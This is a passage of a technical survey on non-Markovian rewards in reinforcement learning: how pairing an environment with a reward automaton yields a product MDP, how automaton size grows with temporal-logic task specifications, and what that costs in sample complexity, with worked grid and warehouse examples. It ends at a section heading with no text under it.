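# State-space blowup and sample complexity of product constructions for non-Markovian rewards

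## How pairing the environment with an automaton makes history-dependent rewards Markov

Planning and reinforcement learning usually model a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states S, a set of actions A, transition probabilities P(s'|s,a), a reward function R and a discount factor γ, which makes later rewards worth less. "Markov" means that the current state and action determine the reward and the probability of each next state, regardless of earlier events. A solution is a policy, which assigns an action to each state, and the best policy maximizes expected discounted reward.

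In many tasks, the dynamics satisfy this assumption but the reward does not. A robot should be rewarded for delivering coffee only if somebody asked for it, but the state in which it hands over the cup may be the same either way. *Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1996) calls such a model a decision process with non-Markovian reward (NMRDP). The environment moves as in an MDP, but the reward depends on the history. The paper's remedy, which is still the standard one, is to add a memory to the state, large enough to track whatever part of the history the reward depends on, and solve the enlarged problem as an ordinary MDP. When the memory is a finite automaton, the enlarged problem is the product of environment and automaton, or product MDP.

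### One bit of memory

*Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2011) gives a two-state example in which a proposition p is false in s0 and true in s1. In s0, action a leads to s1 with probability 0.1 and action b with probability 0.5; otherwise the environment stays in s0. In s1, the agent can stay or go back to s0. It earns a reward only the first time p is true.

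No function of the current state can express this reward, because it would have to give a reward for s1 on the first visit and not on the second. Letting the reward depend on the whole transition doesn't help either, because the agent can go back to s0 and repeat the same transition (s0, b, s1). Rewarding the agent whenever it is in s1 would change the task, since the best policy would then be to reach s1 and stay there.

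Adding one bit to the state, recording whether p was true at some earlier step, makes the reward Markov. There are now four states instead of two, and only the state "s1, not before" gives a reward. The transition probabilities between s0 and s1 don't change, and an ordinary MDP solver can now be used. With a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, starting in s0 is worth about 0.82 under action b and about 0.47 under action a, so b is the right choice. Once the bit flips, every action is worth zero.

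The memory a task needs depends on exactly what the designer means by it. Bacchus and colleagues list several readings of "achieve G". Rewarding every state where G holds needs no memory. Rewarding only the first such state, or every state from the first one onwards, needs one bit. Rewarding G at most once every k steps needs a record of how long ago G last held.

Making the entire history the state also makes the reward Markov, but it is impractical because the number of histories grows exponentially with the horizon. With four actions, there are more than a million sequences of ten moves. Over an unbounded horizon, this approach needs infinitely many states, even when one bit of memory would be enough.

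### Labels, automata and reward machines

In an NMRDP, the reward function maps a finite sequence of states and actions to a number. There are infinitely many such sequences, so a table can't list them all and the function needs a compact description. Bacchus and colleagues used formulas of a temporal logic about the past, in which "first time only" becomes "G holds now, and at the previous step G had never yet held". Most later work compiles the description into an automaton or starts from one.

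A labelling function L converts each environment step into a label, the set of high-level events that hold at that step, such as "coffee picked up" or "at the office". The automaton takes these labels as input instead of raw environment states. It has a finite set of states Q, a start state q0 and a transition function δ that maps the current automaton state and a label to the next automaton state. Unless stated otherwise, the automaton is deterministic, meaning that each combination of state and label has exactly one successor.

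A reward machine is an automaton that also outputs a reward on each transition. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) calls this a simple reward machine; in the paper's general version, each machine state outputs a whole reward function over environment transitions. The difference doesn't affect anything below. In the paper's standard example, an agent in an office must bring coffee to a desk without stepping on the decorations. The machine stays in its start state until the agent picks up coffee, then moves to a second state, and outputs a reward of 1 when the agent then reaches the desk. Stepping on a decoration ends the episode with no reward. Reaching the desk without coffee leaves the machine in its start state.

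The automaton must keep track of anything that will affect reward later, even if it has no effect now. In a mining task from *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), the agent finds equipment, then either gold or platinum, but receives no reward until it reaches the marketplace, where it gets a reward of 1 for gold or 1.1 for platinum. The machine therefore needs separate states for "has gold" and "has platinum".

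The automaton's finite memory also limits which rewards the method can handle. A reward machine with one state can express any Markovian reward. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that machines with more states can express exactly those rewards that distinguish between histories by a finite set of regular expressions, the patterns that finite automata recognise. They cannot express a reward that depends on an unbounded count, such as how many times the agent has ever entered a room. They can handle a count up to a fixed cap, which requires one automaton state per value.

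### The product

A state of the product MDP is a pair (s, q) of an environment state and an automaton state. The agent picks an action a, the environment moves to s', the automaton reads the label of that step and moves to q'. Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes*, derive the transition rule in two steps. The chain rule of probability always allows

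P(s', q' | s, q, a) = P(s' | s, q, a) · P(q' | s', q, s, a).

The environment is Markovian and pays no attention to the automaton, so q drops out of the first factor. The automaton looks only at its own state and the label, so the second factor shrinks as well:

P(s', q' | s, q, a) = P(s' | s, a) · P(q' | q, label).

For a deterministic automaton the second factor is 1 if q' = δ(q, label) and 0 otherwise. The reward splits the same way, into whatever Markovian reward the environment pays by itself plus the reward on the automaton's transition from q to q'. Both parts are functions of the current pair, the action and the next pair, so the product is an MDP in the ordinary sense and any algorithm for MDPs runs on it. (Learners can also exploit the fact that the first factor does not contain q, but nothing forces them to; a structure-oblivious learner treats (s, q) and (s, q̂) as unrelated states.)

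Papers differ on small conventions that matter when counting steps. Toro Icarte and colleagues compute the label from the full transition (s, a, s'). *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) computes it from the next state alone and lets the automaton read the initial state's label before the first action, so an agent that starts on a goal gets credit for it. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues, 2024) uses the state and action, and allows the automaton to be random. In its laundry example, the washing machine starts with probability 0.95 if the agent holds an access card and 0.01 if it doesn't, so the second factor of the rule can lie strictly between 0 and 1.

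This assumes that the agent knows q. The agent can compute q if it has the automaton and observes the labels; otherwise, the environment must provide it. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) does the latter, adding the exact state of the reward machine to the agent's observation to make its tasks Markovian. Without q, the problem is partially observable, which makes it much harder.

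### Why solving the product solves the original task

The equivalence result of Bacchus and colleagues covers any enlarged MDP that meets a few conditions. Every enlarged state must map back to one environment state, and every environment state s must have a start version, meaning s with an empty history. Beyond that:

- If action a takes the environment from s to s' with probability p, then each enlarged version of s moves under a, with the same probability p, to exactly one version of s'.
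- Along any possible trajectory that begins in a start version, the enlarged MDP pays at each step what the NMRDP pays for the history up to that step.

Under these conditions the trajectories of the two processes match one to one, with equal probabilities and equal rewards. A policy on the enlarged MDP therefore has the same expected value as the history-dependent policy it induces on the NMRDP. An optimal policy of the enlarged MDP also induces an optimal policy of the original, even when compared with policies that use more of the history than the memory keeps. Any such policy is also a history-dependent policy on the enlarged MDP, and in a discounted MDP with finitely many states and actions, the best policy that depends only on the current state does as well as any history-dependent policy.

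*Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces* (Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi, 2017) proves that the product of the environment with automata meets the conditions. The proof also covers several reward formulas with one automaton each, where the product state is (q1, ..., qm, s). The first condition holds because each automaton is deterministic and has only one possible next state once the environment has moved to s'.

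Shehab and colleagues write the induced policy as π(a | s, history) = π_product(a | s, δ*(q0, L(history))), where δ* means running the automaton over all the labels so far. To follow this policy, the agent only has to update q once per step and look up its action in a table with |S||Q| rows. Two histories of different lengths that end in the same pair (s, q) get the same action, and this does not reduce the achievable return.

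### A grid with sites to visit

A small example is a 10 × 10 grid with four actions, one for each direction. A move into a wall leaves the agent where it is. Of the 100 cells, n are sites, and the tasks concern which sites the agent has visited and in what order. Moves may occasionally slip sideways, but this doesn't affect the counts. Without memory, there are 100 × 4 = 400 state-action pairs. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) uses a similar environment, an "Office World" of 15 by 11 cells with sub-tasks that the agent must accomplish in a set order.

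If the agent receives a reward of 1 once it has visited sites A, B and C in that order, the automaton needs four states.

| Automaton state | Progress so far | Label that advances it | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q0 | none | A | q1 | 0 |
| q1 | A | B | q2 | 0 |
| q2 | A, then B | C | q3 | 1 |
| q3 | all three in order | none | stays in q3 | 0 |

An agent that crosses C on its way to A gets no credit, because the automaton stays in q0 when the agent reaches C. The product has 100 × 4 = 400 states, which raises the number of state-action pairs from 400 in the environment to 1,600. In a cell halfway between A and C, the four moves have the same effects in every automaton state, but the best move is towards A in q0 and towards C in q2, so the policy needs a separate row for each combination of cell and automaton state. Other tasks over the same sites can need many more than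 four automaton states.

Those 1,600 pairs cover the full product, which combines every environment state with every automaton state, but the agent can't reach all of it. The automaton reads a cell's label when the agent arrives, so the agent is never on A with the automaton still in q0, on B in q1, or on C in q2. If the agent starts on a cell that is not a site and keeps moving after completing the task, it can reach 397 of the 400 product states. If the episode ends on completion, q3 occurs only with C, leaving 298 reachable states. The agent acts in 297 of them, which gives 1,188 state-action pairs.

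The saving is modest in an open grid, but a one-way door would increase it. If the door led from a half of the grid containing A to a half containing B and C, no cell in the first half would ever occur with q2 or q3. The algorithm of Bacchus and colleagues builds the enlarged MDP outwards from the start states, so it never generates an unreachable pair. The forward-search planners that Thiébaux and colleagues had in mind construct even fewer states, only those the search explores. A learner never visits an unreachable pair and so spends no samples there, but guarantees written in terms of |S||Q||A| still include such pairs, so they can overstate how many samples the learner needs.

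### Sample complexity, PAC guarantees and regret

A larger state space increases the computation needed by a planner that is given P and R. A learner has to find out P and R by acting, so it also needs more experience. Its sample complexity is the number of environment steps or episodes it needs to find a near-optimal policy with high probability. A probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee bounds the number needed to find a policy within ε of optimal with probability at least 1 − δ.

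A variant of this guarantee applies to agents that never stop to output a final policy. *Directed Exploration in PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the definition, which goes back to Sham Kakade in 2003. An algorithm is PAC-MDP if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of time steps at which its current policy is more than ε worse than optimal is bounded by a polynomial in |S|, |A|, 1/ε, log(1/δ), 1/(1 − γ) and the largest reward. Trapasso and colleagues prove their guarantee in this form.

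Regret is the reward lost during learning compared with an optimal policy. Bourel and colleagues define it after T steps as T times the optimal average reward per step, minus the reward the agent has collected. Their optimal policy uses the same reward machine as the agent, so this regret measures how well the agent learns the task as the machine defines it, and would not reveal that the machine defines the wrong task.

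The measures can rank algorithms differently. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook by Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, explains that a PAC analysis evaluates the policy at the end of learning, while regret adds up the reward missed along the way. Kakade's count also differs from regret because it ignores how far a mistake exceeds ε. Suppose ε is 0.1. A learner that falls short by 10 on 100 steps and is perfect otherwise has a count of 100 and a total loss of 1,000. Another that falls short by 0.5 on 1,000 steps and is perfect otherwise has a higher count, 1,000, but a total loss of only 500. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs* (2020) describes this reversal and shows how to convert a bound on the count into a bound on regret. In the other direction, *Beyond No Regret* (2021) notes that any low-regret algorithm yields a PAC guarantee, but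 it also constructs MDPs on which low-regret algorithms are provably suboptimal by the PAC standard. A small regret bound on a product therefore gives a useful guarantee about its sample complexity, though not necessarily the best possible one.

Both kinds of bound normally grow with the number of states, which the product multiplies by |Q|. The equivalence theorem equates the values of policies but doesn't address how hard those policies are to find. Any task that needs only finite memory can have a Markov reward on a larger state space, so the remaining question is how much harder the larger space makes it to find a policy.

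## How large the automaton grows with the task

In the 10 × 10 grid, the task "A, then B, then C" needed an automaton with four states. For n sites in a fixed order, the automaton has n + 1 states, one for each stage of progress, so ten sites give 11 automaton states and 1,100 product states. If the agent may visit the same ten sites in any order, the automaton needs one state for each set of sites visited so far. Ten sites have 2^10 = 1,024 subsets, which makes 102,400 product states. Allowing any order makes the task easier to carry out, since the agent can choose its own route, but makes the product about 93 times larger.

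No smaller automaton works. Suppose two histories leave the agent with different visited sets X and Y, and site i is in X but not in Y. If X is incomplete, suppose the agent next visits every site except i. This earns the reward after X but not after Y, because site i is still missing from Y. If X is complete, the agent has already collected its reward, so a tour of all the sites earns the reward after Y but not after X. In both cases the same future events must earn different rewards, so the two histories can't share an automaton state. There are 2^n possible visited sets, so the automaton needs at least 2^n states.

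The same test works for any task with finite memory. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, the smallest automaton has exactly one state for each class of histories that lead to the same outcome under every continuation.

Partial order constraints give automaton sizes in between. If the ten sites form two lists of five, and the agent must follow the order within each list but may switch between lists, then each list has six stages of progress and the automaton has 6 × 6 = 36 states.

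The proof assumes that every continuation is possible, but an environment can rule some out. If the sites lie along a corridor and the agent starts at one end, it can't reach the fifth site without passing the first four, so only 11 sets of visited sites can occur. On the open grid, however, 97,280 of the 102,400 product states remain reachable as long as no site blocks the way to another cell.

### Counts and windows

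If the agent must visit each of n sites k times, in any order, the automaton needs a count from 0 to k for every site, which makes (k + 1)^n states. This number is also a lower bound. Suppose two incomplete histories differ in their count for site i, and the agent then visits i just often enough to bring the larger count to k, and every other site k times. This completes the task after one history but not the other, so the two histories need different states. Two visits to each of ten sites take 3^10 = 59,049 states, and three visits to each take 4^10, just over a million. A task that only requires 20 visits in total, to any of the sites, needs 21 states.

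Other rewards depend on the last k labels, and an automaton that stores this window has one state per label string. In the grid, each label is one of the ten sites or "no site", so there are 11^5 = 161,051 strings of length five. A reward for seeing the same label as exactly five steps earlier needs a separate state for each string, because any two different windows disagree at some position, and once that position is five steps back, the next label can match one window and not the other. Many rewards need fewer states. "A within the last five steps" depends only on how long ago the agent last saw A, which takes six states.

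| Task in the grid with ten sites | Automaton states | Product states |
|---|---|---|
| All sites in a fixed order | 11 | 1,100 |
| Two lists of five, each in order | 36 | 3,600 |
| All sites in any order | 1,024 | 102,400 |
| Each site twice, in any order | 59,049 | 5,904,900 |
| Same label as five steps earlier | 161,051 | 16,105,100 |

The memory is small in all of these cases, since ten bits can record which of 1,024 states the automaton is in. The numbers are large because every combination gets its own row in a table, so some methods keep counters as separate registers.

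### From a formula to a deterministic automaton

Designers often write a task as a formula and let a tool build the automaton, so the size of the automaton relative to the length of the formula matters too. An LTLf formula combines events with "and", "or" and "not", and with the temporal operators X ("at the next step") and U ("until"). F ("eventually") and G ("always") are common abbreviations. LDLf adds regular expressions over events and can express every property that a finite automaton can recognise, including some that LTLf cannot, such as "an even number of visits to A". Brafman and colleagues point out that this extra power doesn't raise the worst-case complexity.

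The standard translation has two stages, each of which can increase the automaton's size exponentially. The first stage produces a nondeterministic automaton, in which a state may have several successors for the same label. Such an automaton accepts a history if at least one possible run ends in an accepting state.

Brafman and colleagues describe a construction by De Giacomo and Vardi in which each automaton state is a set of subformulas that the rest of the trace must satisfy. For the task "every request for coffee eventually gets coffee", or G(request → F coffee), the automaton starts with the whole formula as its only requirement. It adds "F coffee" to the set when a request arrives without coffee, and removes "F coffee" when coffee arrives. This formula produces only two sets, but a formula with m subformulas can produce up to 2^m, which is the first exponential. The operators "or" and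 "eventually" can make the automaton nondeterministic because they can be satisfied in more than one way. For example, in F(a ∧ X b), each occurrence of a may or may not be the one that b follows.

The equivalence theorem requires a deterministic automaton, so the second stage applies the subset construction, which builds one that tracks every state the nondeterministic automaton could be in. The nondeterministic automaton has up to 2^m states, so the deterministic one has at most 2^(2^m).

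The second stage can greatly enlarge the automaton even for a simple delayed reward. Suppose the agent earns a reward whenever event a happened exactly ten steps ago. A nondeterministic automaton needs 12 states: one for waiting and 11 for counting the steps after a nondeterministically chosen occurrence of a. A deterministic automaton must record whether a occurred in each of the last 11 labels, including the current one, which takes 2^11 = 2,048 states. The formula for this task contains ten X operators, so the number of states is still only singly exponential in the formula's length.

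Some tools build a deterministic automaton directly. *Fast Obligation Translation and Synthesis* (Duret-Lutz, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) uses the remaining formula as the automaton state and rewrites it after each label. For example, F A ∧ F B ∧ F C becomes F A ∧ F C once the agent has visited B. The method merges formulas that are equivalent as Boolean combinations of their temporal parts, which keeps the number of states finite. With m such parts there are 2^(2^m) different Boolean combinations, so the direct construction has the same worst case as the two-stage one.

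### A task that needs both exponentials

Some tasks need an automaton of doubly exponential size, regardless of the construction. Suppose a warehouse robot scans crates, each carrying an n-bit code. At the exit, a screen shows an n-bit code, and the robot earns a reward if it has scanned a crate with that code. All codes arrive one bit per step.

The formula for this task is short. Let "crate" and "exit" mark the step just before a code begins, let "one" mean that the current bit is 1, and let X^j stand for j nested X operators. The main part is then

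F(crate ∧ for every j from 1 to n: (X^j one ↔ F(exit ∧ X^j one))).

In words, there is a crate whose bits all match the bits at the exit. A few more short conditions fix the format, for example that there is only one exit. Since X^j has length j, the length of the whole formula is proportional to n².

A nondeterministic automaton can pick one crate, store its n bits and compare them with the exit code, which takes a few times 2^n states. In a deterministic automaton, the state when the robot reaches the exit must determine the whole set of codes scanned so far, because any of the crates may turn out to match. The proof is the same as for sites in any order, with codes in place of sites. If two sets of codes differ, some code w is in only one of them, and showing w at the exit earns a reward after one history and not after the other. There are 2^n codes and therefore 2^(2^n) sets of codes,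 so the deterministic automaton needs at least 2^(2^n) states.

With three bits, there are 256 possible sets. With five bits there are about 4.3 billion, while the nondeterministic automaton has well under 1,000 states. With eight bits there are more than 10^77. As with the corridor, the environment may limit how many of these sets can occur. In a warehouse with six fixed crates, there are at most 2^6 = 64 different sets that the robot can have scanned.

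Because the formula has length proportional to n², the lower bound in terms of its length |φ| is 2^(2^Ω(√|φ|)), where Ω hides a constant factor. In *Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces*, Bansal, Li and colleagues (2023) prove a bound of the same form for infinite traces on which every finite prefix satisfies a given LTLf formula. This corresponds to a task where the agent must keep the formula true at every step. For these tasks, even a nondeterministic automaton needs doubly exponential size in the worst case.

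### Why formulas about the past cost one exponential

Bacchus and colleagues wrote their rewards in a logic of the past, and its translation is much simpler. The basic operators are "previously φ" and "φ since ψ", and the value of each depends only on the current label and on values from the step before:

φ since ψ holds now if ψ holds now, or if φ holds now and "φ since ψ" held at the previous step.

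The automaton can therefore store one truth value for each temporal subformula and update all of them at every step. A formula with m temporal subformulas needs at most 2^m + 1 states: one for each combination of truth values, plus a start state. The automaton is deterministic from the outset, because the past is already fixed and leaves no choice between transitions.

The bound can be far above the true size. The formula "once C, and before that B, and before that A", where "once" means at some step up to now, has three nested subformulas and so up to eight combinations of truth values. But an outer subformula can be true only if the ones inside it are, which leaves the four stages of progress from the grid. Exponential growth is sometimes necessary, though, because "once A and once B and ..." for ten sites uses all 1,024 combinations.

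A deterministic automaton for a formula with future operators may have to track many possible matches at once. In the warehouse formula, each crate starts a separate attempt to match the exit code. For a past formula, the automaton only has to track the values of the subformulas at the current step.

Writing the warehouse task in past-time logic doesn't make its automaton any smaller, though. The automaton needs at least 2^(2^n) states, and a past formula with m temporal subformulas gives only about 2^m, so the formula for this task needs roughly 2^n temporal subformulas. The designer would in effect have to list the codes one by one. Past-time logic guarantees a smaller automaton for a formula of a given length, but the formula may have to be exponentially longer.

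### Infinite traces

LTLf and past-time logic describe finite histories, which suits rewards that arrive at particular steps. Full LTL describes infinite traces and can express requirements that can't be decided from any finite history. In an example from *Omega-Regular Decision Processes* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023), a robot must visit a clean and a dirty laboratory infinitely often, and may re-enter its starting cell only finitely many times.

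An automaton on infinite traces needs a different acceptance rule. A Büchi automaton accepts if its run visits accepting states infinitely often. A deterministic Büchi automaton can't express "the robot re-enters its starting cell only finitely many times". It would have to reach an accepting state whenever the robot stayed away from that cell for long enough. The robot could then re-enter the cell each time the automaton reached an accepting state, and the automaton would wrongly accept a trace with infinitely many re-entries.

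One solution is a deterministic Rabin automaton. It has a list of pairs of state sets, and it accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits the first set only finitely often and the second infinitely often. In *LTLf Synthesis on Probabilistic Systems*, Wells, Kavraki and colleagues (2020) compared this approach on finite tasks with translating the LTLf formula directly into an ordinary deterministic automaton. To use LTL tools for the Rabin approach, they added a "terminate" action, an end state and an event "alive" that holds until the agent terminates. Both approaches have the same worst-case bound, but the direct translation scaled better in their case studies.

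Another solution allows some nondeterminism. A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton can make nondeterministic jumps at first, but behaves deterministically once it reaches its accepting part. In the product, each jump becomes an extra action that the agent can choose. For the robot, jumping means committing never to re-enter its starting cell. A commitment made too early can fail, but the robot can wait as long as necessary because any finite number of re-entries is allowed.

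An agent can't always choose a nondeterministic automaton's moves correctly step by step, because the right choice may depend on random events that haven't happened yet. Hahn and colleagues use automata that are "good for MDPs", which means that in any MDP, an agent choosing both its actions and the automaton's moves step by step can satisfy the task with the same probability as the best policy for the original problem. Each action in their product pairs an environment action with a next automaton state, so four environment actions and 20 automaton states can give up to 80 actions. Having more actions to explore can offset part of the saving in states.

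Hahn and colleagues also prove a lower bound for a model in which the agent collects rewards in exchange for promises about its future behaviour. If the promises are LTL formulas, computing a near-optimal strategy is 2EXPTIME-hard, meaning that it takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. Solving an ordinary discounted MDP takes time polynomial in its size, so no general method can turn these problems into equivalent MDPs in singly exponential time. The doubly exponential growth may appear in the number of states, the number of actions or only the time needed to construct the MDP.

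### Deadlines and real-valued time

When a task has a deadline, the automaton must track elapsed time. If the task is "whenever a happens, b must follow within T steps", the automaton only has to track the age of the oldest unanswered a, because a single b answers every earlier one. This takes T + 2 states, including one for "nothing pending" and one for failure. If b must instead follow exactly T steps after each a, the automaton must record which of the last T steps contained an a, which takes at least 2^T states. For T = 30, the first task needs 32 states and the second more than a billion.

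If events can happen at any real-valued time, the event a can occur any number of times within one time unit, so no finite automaton is enough for the "exactly T later" task. Signal temporal logic (STL) expresses tasks of this kind. Its basic statements are inequalities about measured quantities, such as "the position is above 3", and its operators carry time intervals. STL also defines a robustness score, the margin by which a trace satisfies or violates a formula.

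*Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) turns STL formulas into reward machines whose memory is a growing list. The method first translates the formula into a one-clock alternating timed automaton, in which a transition can create several copies of the automaton that must all succeed. Each new deadline creates a copy with its own clock set to zero. Each entry in the memory list holds a clock value and the probability of each automaton location at that value. The probabilities come from treating measurements near a boundary as uncertain.

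In the paper's worked example, the agent must reach the region between positions 3 and 5 and return within one time unit whenever it leaves. At position 3.1, just inside the boundary, the machine assigns probability 0.6 to being inside. Of the remaining 0.4, 0.2 stays assigned to monitoring for later departures and 0.2 moves to a new entry with a fresh clock. The next measurement, exactly on the boundary at 5.0, creates a third entry.

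Bozkurt and colleagues believe that this growth is hard to avoid with real-valued times. They cap the list at a fixed length and treat entries that don't fit as failures. A policy that earns the maximum return of 1 still satisfies the formula with certainty, because any discarded entry would have reduced the return. But the cap can make a feasible task look impossible.

The experiments used five simulated control problems, including a cart-pole and several robot arms. The agent had to reach one target region and then another without leaving a safe interval. A harder version also required it to return to the centre within 30 steps of visiting either target. The reward-machine agents had a list of up to 50 entries. The comparison agents received the last 5, 50 or 500 signal values, or used a recurrent neural network with 256 hidden units. Without the deadline, the reward-machine agents quickly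 reached a satisfaction rate of 1 and beat the others in all but one environment. With the deadline, the comparison agents did much worse, while the reward-machine agents remained optimal or nearly optimal.

It's hard to tell how much of this advantage comes from the memory, because the comparison agents also had a different reward, based on the robustness score. The test tasks also didn't need a growing list. An ordinary automaton can track the harder task, because the deadline is a whole number of steps and one return to the centre satisfies all pending deadlines. It needs at most 94 states, with 31 possible deadline states for each of three stages of progress, plus one failure state. The list also isn't always much smaller than the raw history. With the five locations of the worked example, a full list of 50 entries holds 300 numbers, while the signal values of a whole episode take 500.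 The list is most useful for tasks with irregular timing or many separate deadlines, which these experiments don't cover.

### Degrees of satisfaction

Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, replace true and false with values between 0 and 1. In their cart-pole task, "balanced" is 1 when the pole is upright and falls to 0 as it tilts to an angle of 0.209. "And" takes the minimum of two values and "or" the maximum. "Eventually φ" takes the highest value of φ along the trace, and "always φ" the lowest. Their quantitative reward monitor is a finite-state machine with real-valued registers that store these running minima and maxima. At each step, it gives a reward proportional to the current value of the formula.

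The paper proves that the number of monitor states grows only linearly with the length of the formula. This is consistent with the 2^n lower bound for n sites in any order because the registers store almost all of the history. A monitor's next state depends only on its current state, not on the label, so the state can record at most how many steps have passed, and it soon settles into a short loop. For ten sites with true-or-false labels, the registers hold ten running maxima, which can take 1,024 combinations of values, as the lower bound requires. With graded labels, there are infinitely many combinations.

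Adalat and Belardinelli define the product's states as pairs of an environment state and a monitor state, without the registers. For the task "eventually A", two histories can end in the same pair with running maxima of 0.9 and 0.2, and the same next step can then give a reward of 0.9 after one and 0.2 after the other. The reward is not Markov on these pairs, so the paper's theorem that a Markov policy on the product is sufficient doesn't hold in general for the product as defined. Adding the registers to the state would fix this, but the linear bound would then no longer describe the size of the memory.

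The experiments mostly concern how often the agent gets a reward. Average task completion during training was higher with quantitative monitors than with true-or-false ones in 11 of 12 environments. The exception was Frozen Lake (59% against 62%). Most differences were small. The largest was in Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-link pendulum and completion rose from 5% to 95%. But the quantitative specification for Acrobot also included a reward for speed that the true-or-false one lacked, so the gain can't be attributed to graded truth values alone. Acrobot's own hand-written reward did better still, at 99%.

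### Formulas used in practice

Most formulas people write produce automata far smaller than the worst case. The coffee-request task needs two automaton states. Adalat and Belardinelli draw a three-state monitor for "a, and b at the same time or later", and the tasks without a deadline in Bozkurt and colleagues' experiments need about four states. An example from Duret-Lutz and colleagues that links two inputs and an output has six. Brafman and colleagues write that the deterministic automaton is manageable in most cases, citing a 2005 paper by Tabakov and Vardi.

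Duret-Lutz and colleagues study how quickly tools can build automata for "obligations", formulas that combine requirements of the form "something bad never happens" and "something good eventually happens". Obligations make up 40 of 55 widely used specification patterns and at least 262 of the 959 formulas collected by an annual competition for synthesis tools. They are easier to handle than general LTL formulas because a tool can reduce their deterministic automata to the smallest possible size in polynomial time.

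Version 2.15 of Spot, a widely used library for LTL and automata, added a new translation for syntactic obligations, which a tool can recognise from their form alone. In a test on 494 formulas with a limit of 60 seconds each, it was substantially faster than the previous version, and guaranteeing the smallest automaton added almost no time.

Part of the speed comes from storing transitions compactly. Ten events give 2^10 = 1,024 possible labels, so an automaton with 1,024 states could need a table of more than a million transitions. The new method replaces each state's row with a diagram of yes-or-no tests on individual events, and stores identical parts of these diagrams only once. This shrinks the transition table but not the number of automaton states, which a product MDP multiplies by the number of environment states.

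The benchmark measures running time, which is only indirect evidence of size. An automaton that a tool writes out in full within a minute can't have anywhere near 10^77 states, but it may still be too large for a learner that has to visit each product state many times. The formulas also come from verification and synthesis, and 310 of the 494 are instances of 17 scalable patterns, so they aren't representative of reward specifications.

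A formula from an easy class can still need a large automaton. "Eventually A, and eventually B, and so on" for ten sites is an obligation, and a tool can minimise its automaton efficiently, but the smallest one still has 1,024 states. The number of parts of the task that can be unfinished at the same time, in any combination, is a better warning sign than the length of the formula. Each new independent goal, count or deadline multiplies the number of states, whereas a fixed sequence adds only one state per site because only one next step is ever open.

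## Minimal and factored products, and what they save a planner

The automaton that a designer or a tool supplies can be much larger than the task needs. For example, an automaton for "visit all ten sites in any order" that records the order of the visits has 9,864,101 states, one for each ordered list of distinct sites. The smallest automaton for the task has 1,024. A planner that uses the larger one does thousands of times more work to find an equally good policy.

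### The smallest automaton

By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, the smallest deterministic automaton has one state per class of equivalent histories, where two histories are equivalent if every continuation yields the same rewards after both. This automaton is unique apart from the names of its states, and it is finite exactly when there are finitely many classes.

The classes can serve as states because the current class and the next label determine the next class. Appending the same label to two equivalent histories produces equivalent histories, since that label followed by any continuation of the longer histories is a continuation of the original ones.

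Finding the smallest automaton equivalent to a given one takes little time. The standard method removes unreachable states, groups the states that output the same rewards on every label, and then splits a group whenever some label leads from its members to different groups. Take an order-recording automaton for two sites, A and B, with the states "none", "A", "B", "A then B" and "B then A". The state "A" gives a reward on label B, and "B" gives one on label A. The other three give no immediate reward on any label, so they start in one group. Label A leads from "none" to the state "A" but leaves the two finished states where they are, so "none" splits off. No label separates "A then B" from "B then A", and merging them leaves four states. An algorithm that John Hopcroft published in 1971 minimizes an automaton in time proportional to |Q| log |Q| for a fixed set of labels.

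Minimising by reward can also merge states that a designer thinks of as opposites. In the coffee task, no further reward is possible after a successful delivery or a broken decoration, so one final state is enough for both.

### Why infinite traces are harder

The theorem does not reliably give the minimum number of states when the automaton reads infinite traces. One example is the task "visit A infinitely often and B infinitely often". No finite history affects whether the agent succeeds, so all histories fall into one equivalence class. A deterministic Büchi automaton that marks accepting states nevertheless needs three states: one where A is needed next, one where B is needed next, and an accepting one for having just completed a round. The smallest automaton is not unique either, because it can check for A first or B first.

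Sven Schewe proved in *Beyond Hyper-Minimisation* (2010) that minimising deterministic Büchi automata is NP-complete. The same holds for deterministic parity automata, in which each state has a number and a run is accepted if the highest number that recurs infinitely often is even. No known algorithm solves NP-complete problems in polynomial time, so tools usually produce automata that are small but may not be the smallest.

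Weak automata, in which no cycle mixes accepting and rejecting states, are one tractable exception. Christof Löding showed in 2001 how to minimise deterministic weak automata about as fast as ordinary ones. Deterministic weak automata express exactly the "obligations" of the previous section, which is why Duret-Lutz and colleagues could guarantee the smallest automaton with almost no extra computation. In 2019, Bader Abu Radi and Orna Kupferman showed that co-Büchi automata, which accept when certain transitions occur only finitely often, can also be minimised in polynomial time if they are allowed nondeterministic choices that depend only on the history so far.

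### Histories that the environment rules out

The smallest automaton has to give the right reward for every sequence of labels, including sequences the environment can never produce. The smallest product can therefore be smaller than the product of the environment and that automaton.

Thiébaux and colleagues illustrate this with an environment with two propositions, p and q, both false at the start. The agent earns a reward whenever q is true and p was true two steps earlier. When both are false, action a makes each true independently with probability 0.8, and action b makes only q true, also with probability 0.8. When only q is true, action a makes p true with probability 0.8. Once p is true, nothing changes.

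If p becomes true before q, the agent is stuck in a state where q will never hold, and it will never earn a reward, however long p has been true. The smallest automaton still distinguishes "p has just become true" from "p was already true", because q could become true next in some other environment. The smallest product has a single copy of this dead-end state.

How much the environment saves depends on its transitions. Bacchus and colleagues use the same reward in an environment where every state can follow every other, and there the four environment states grow to 12. In the environment with the dead end they grow to only six. (Both papers attach rewards to states instead of transitions, which can require a few more states.)

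### Three ways to build the product

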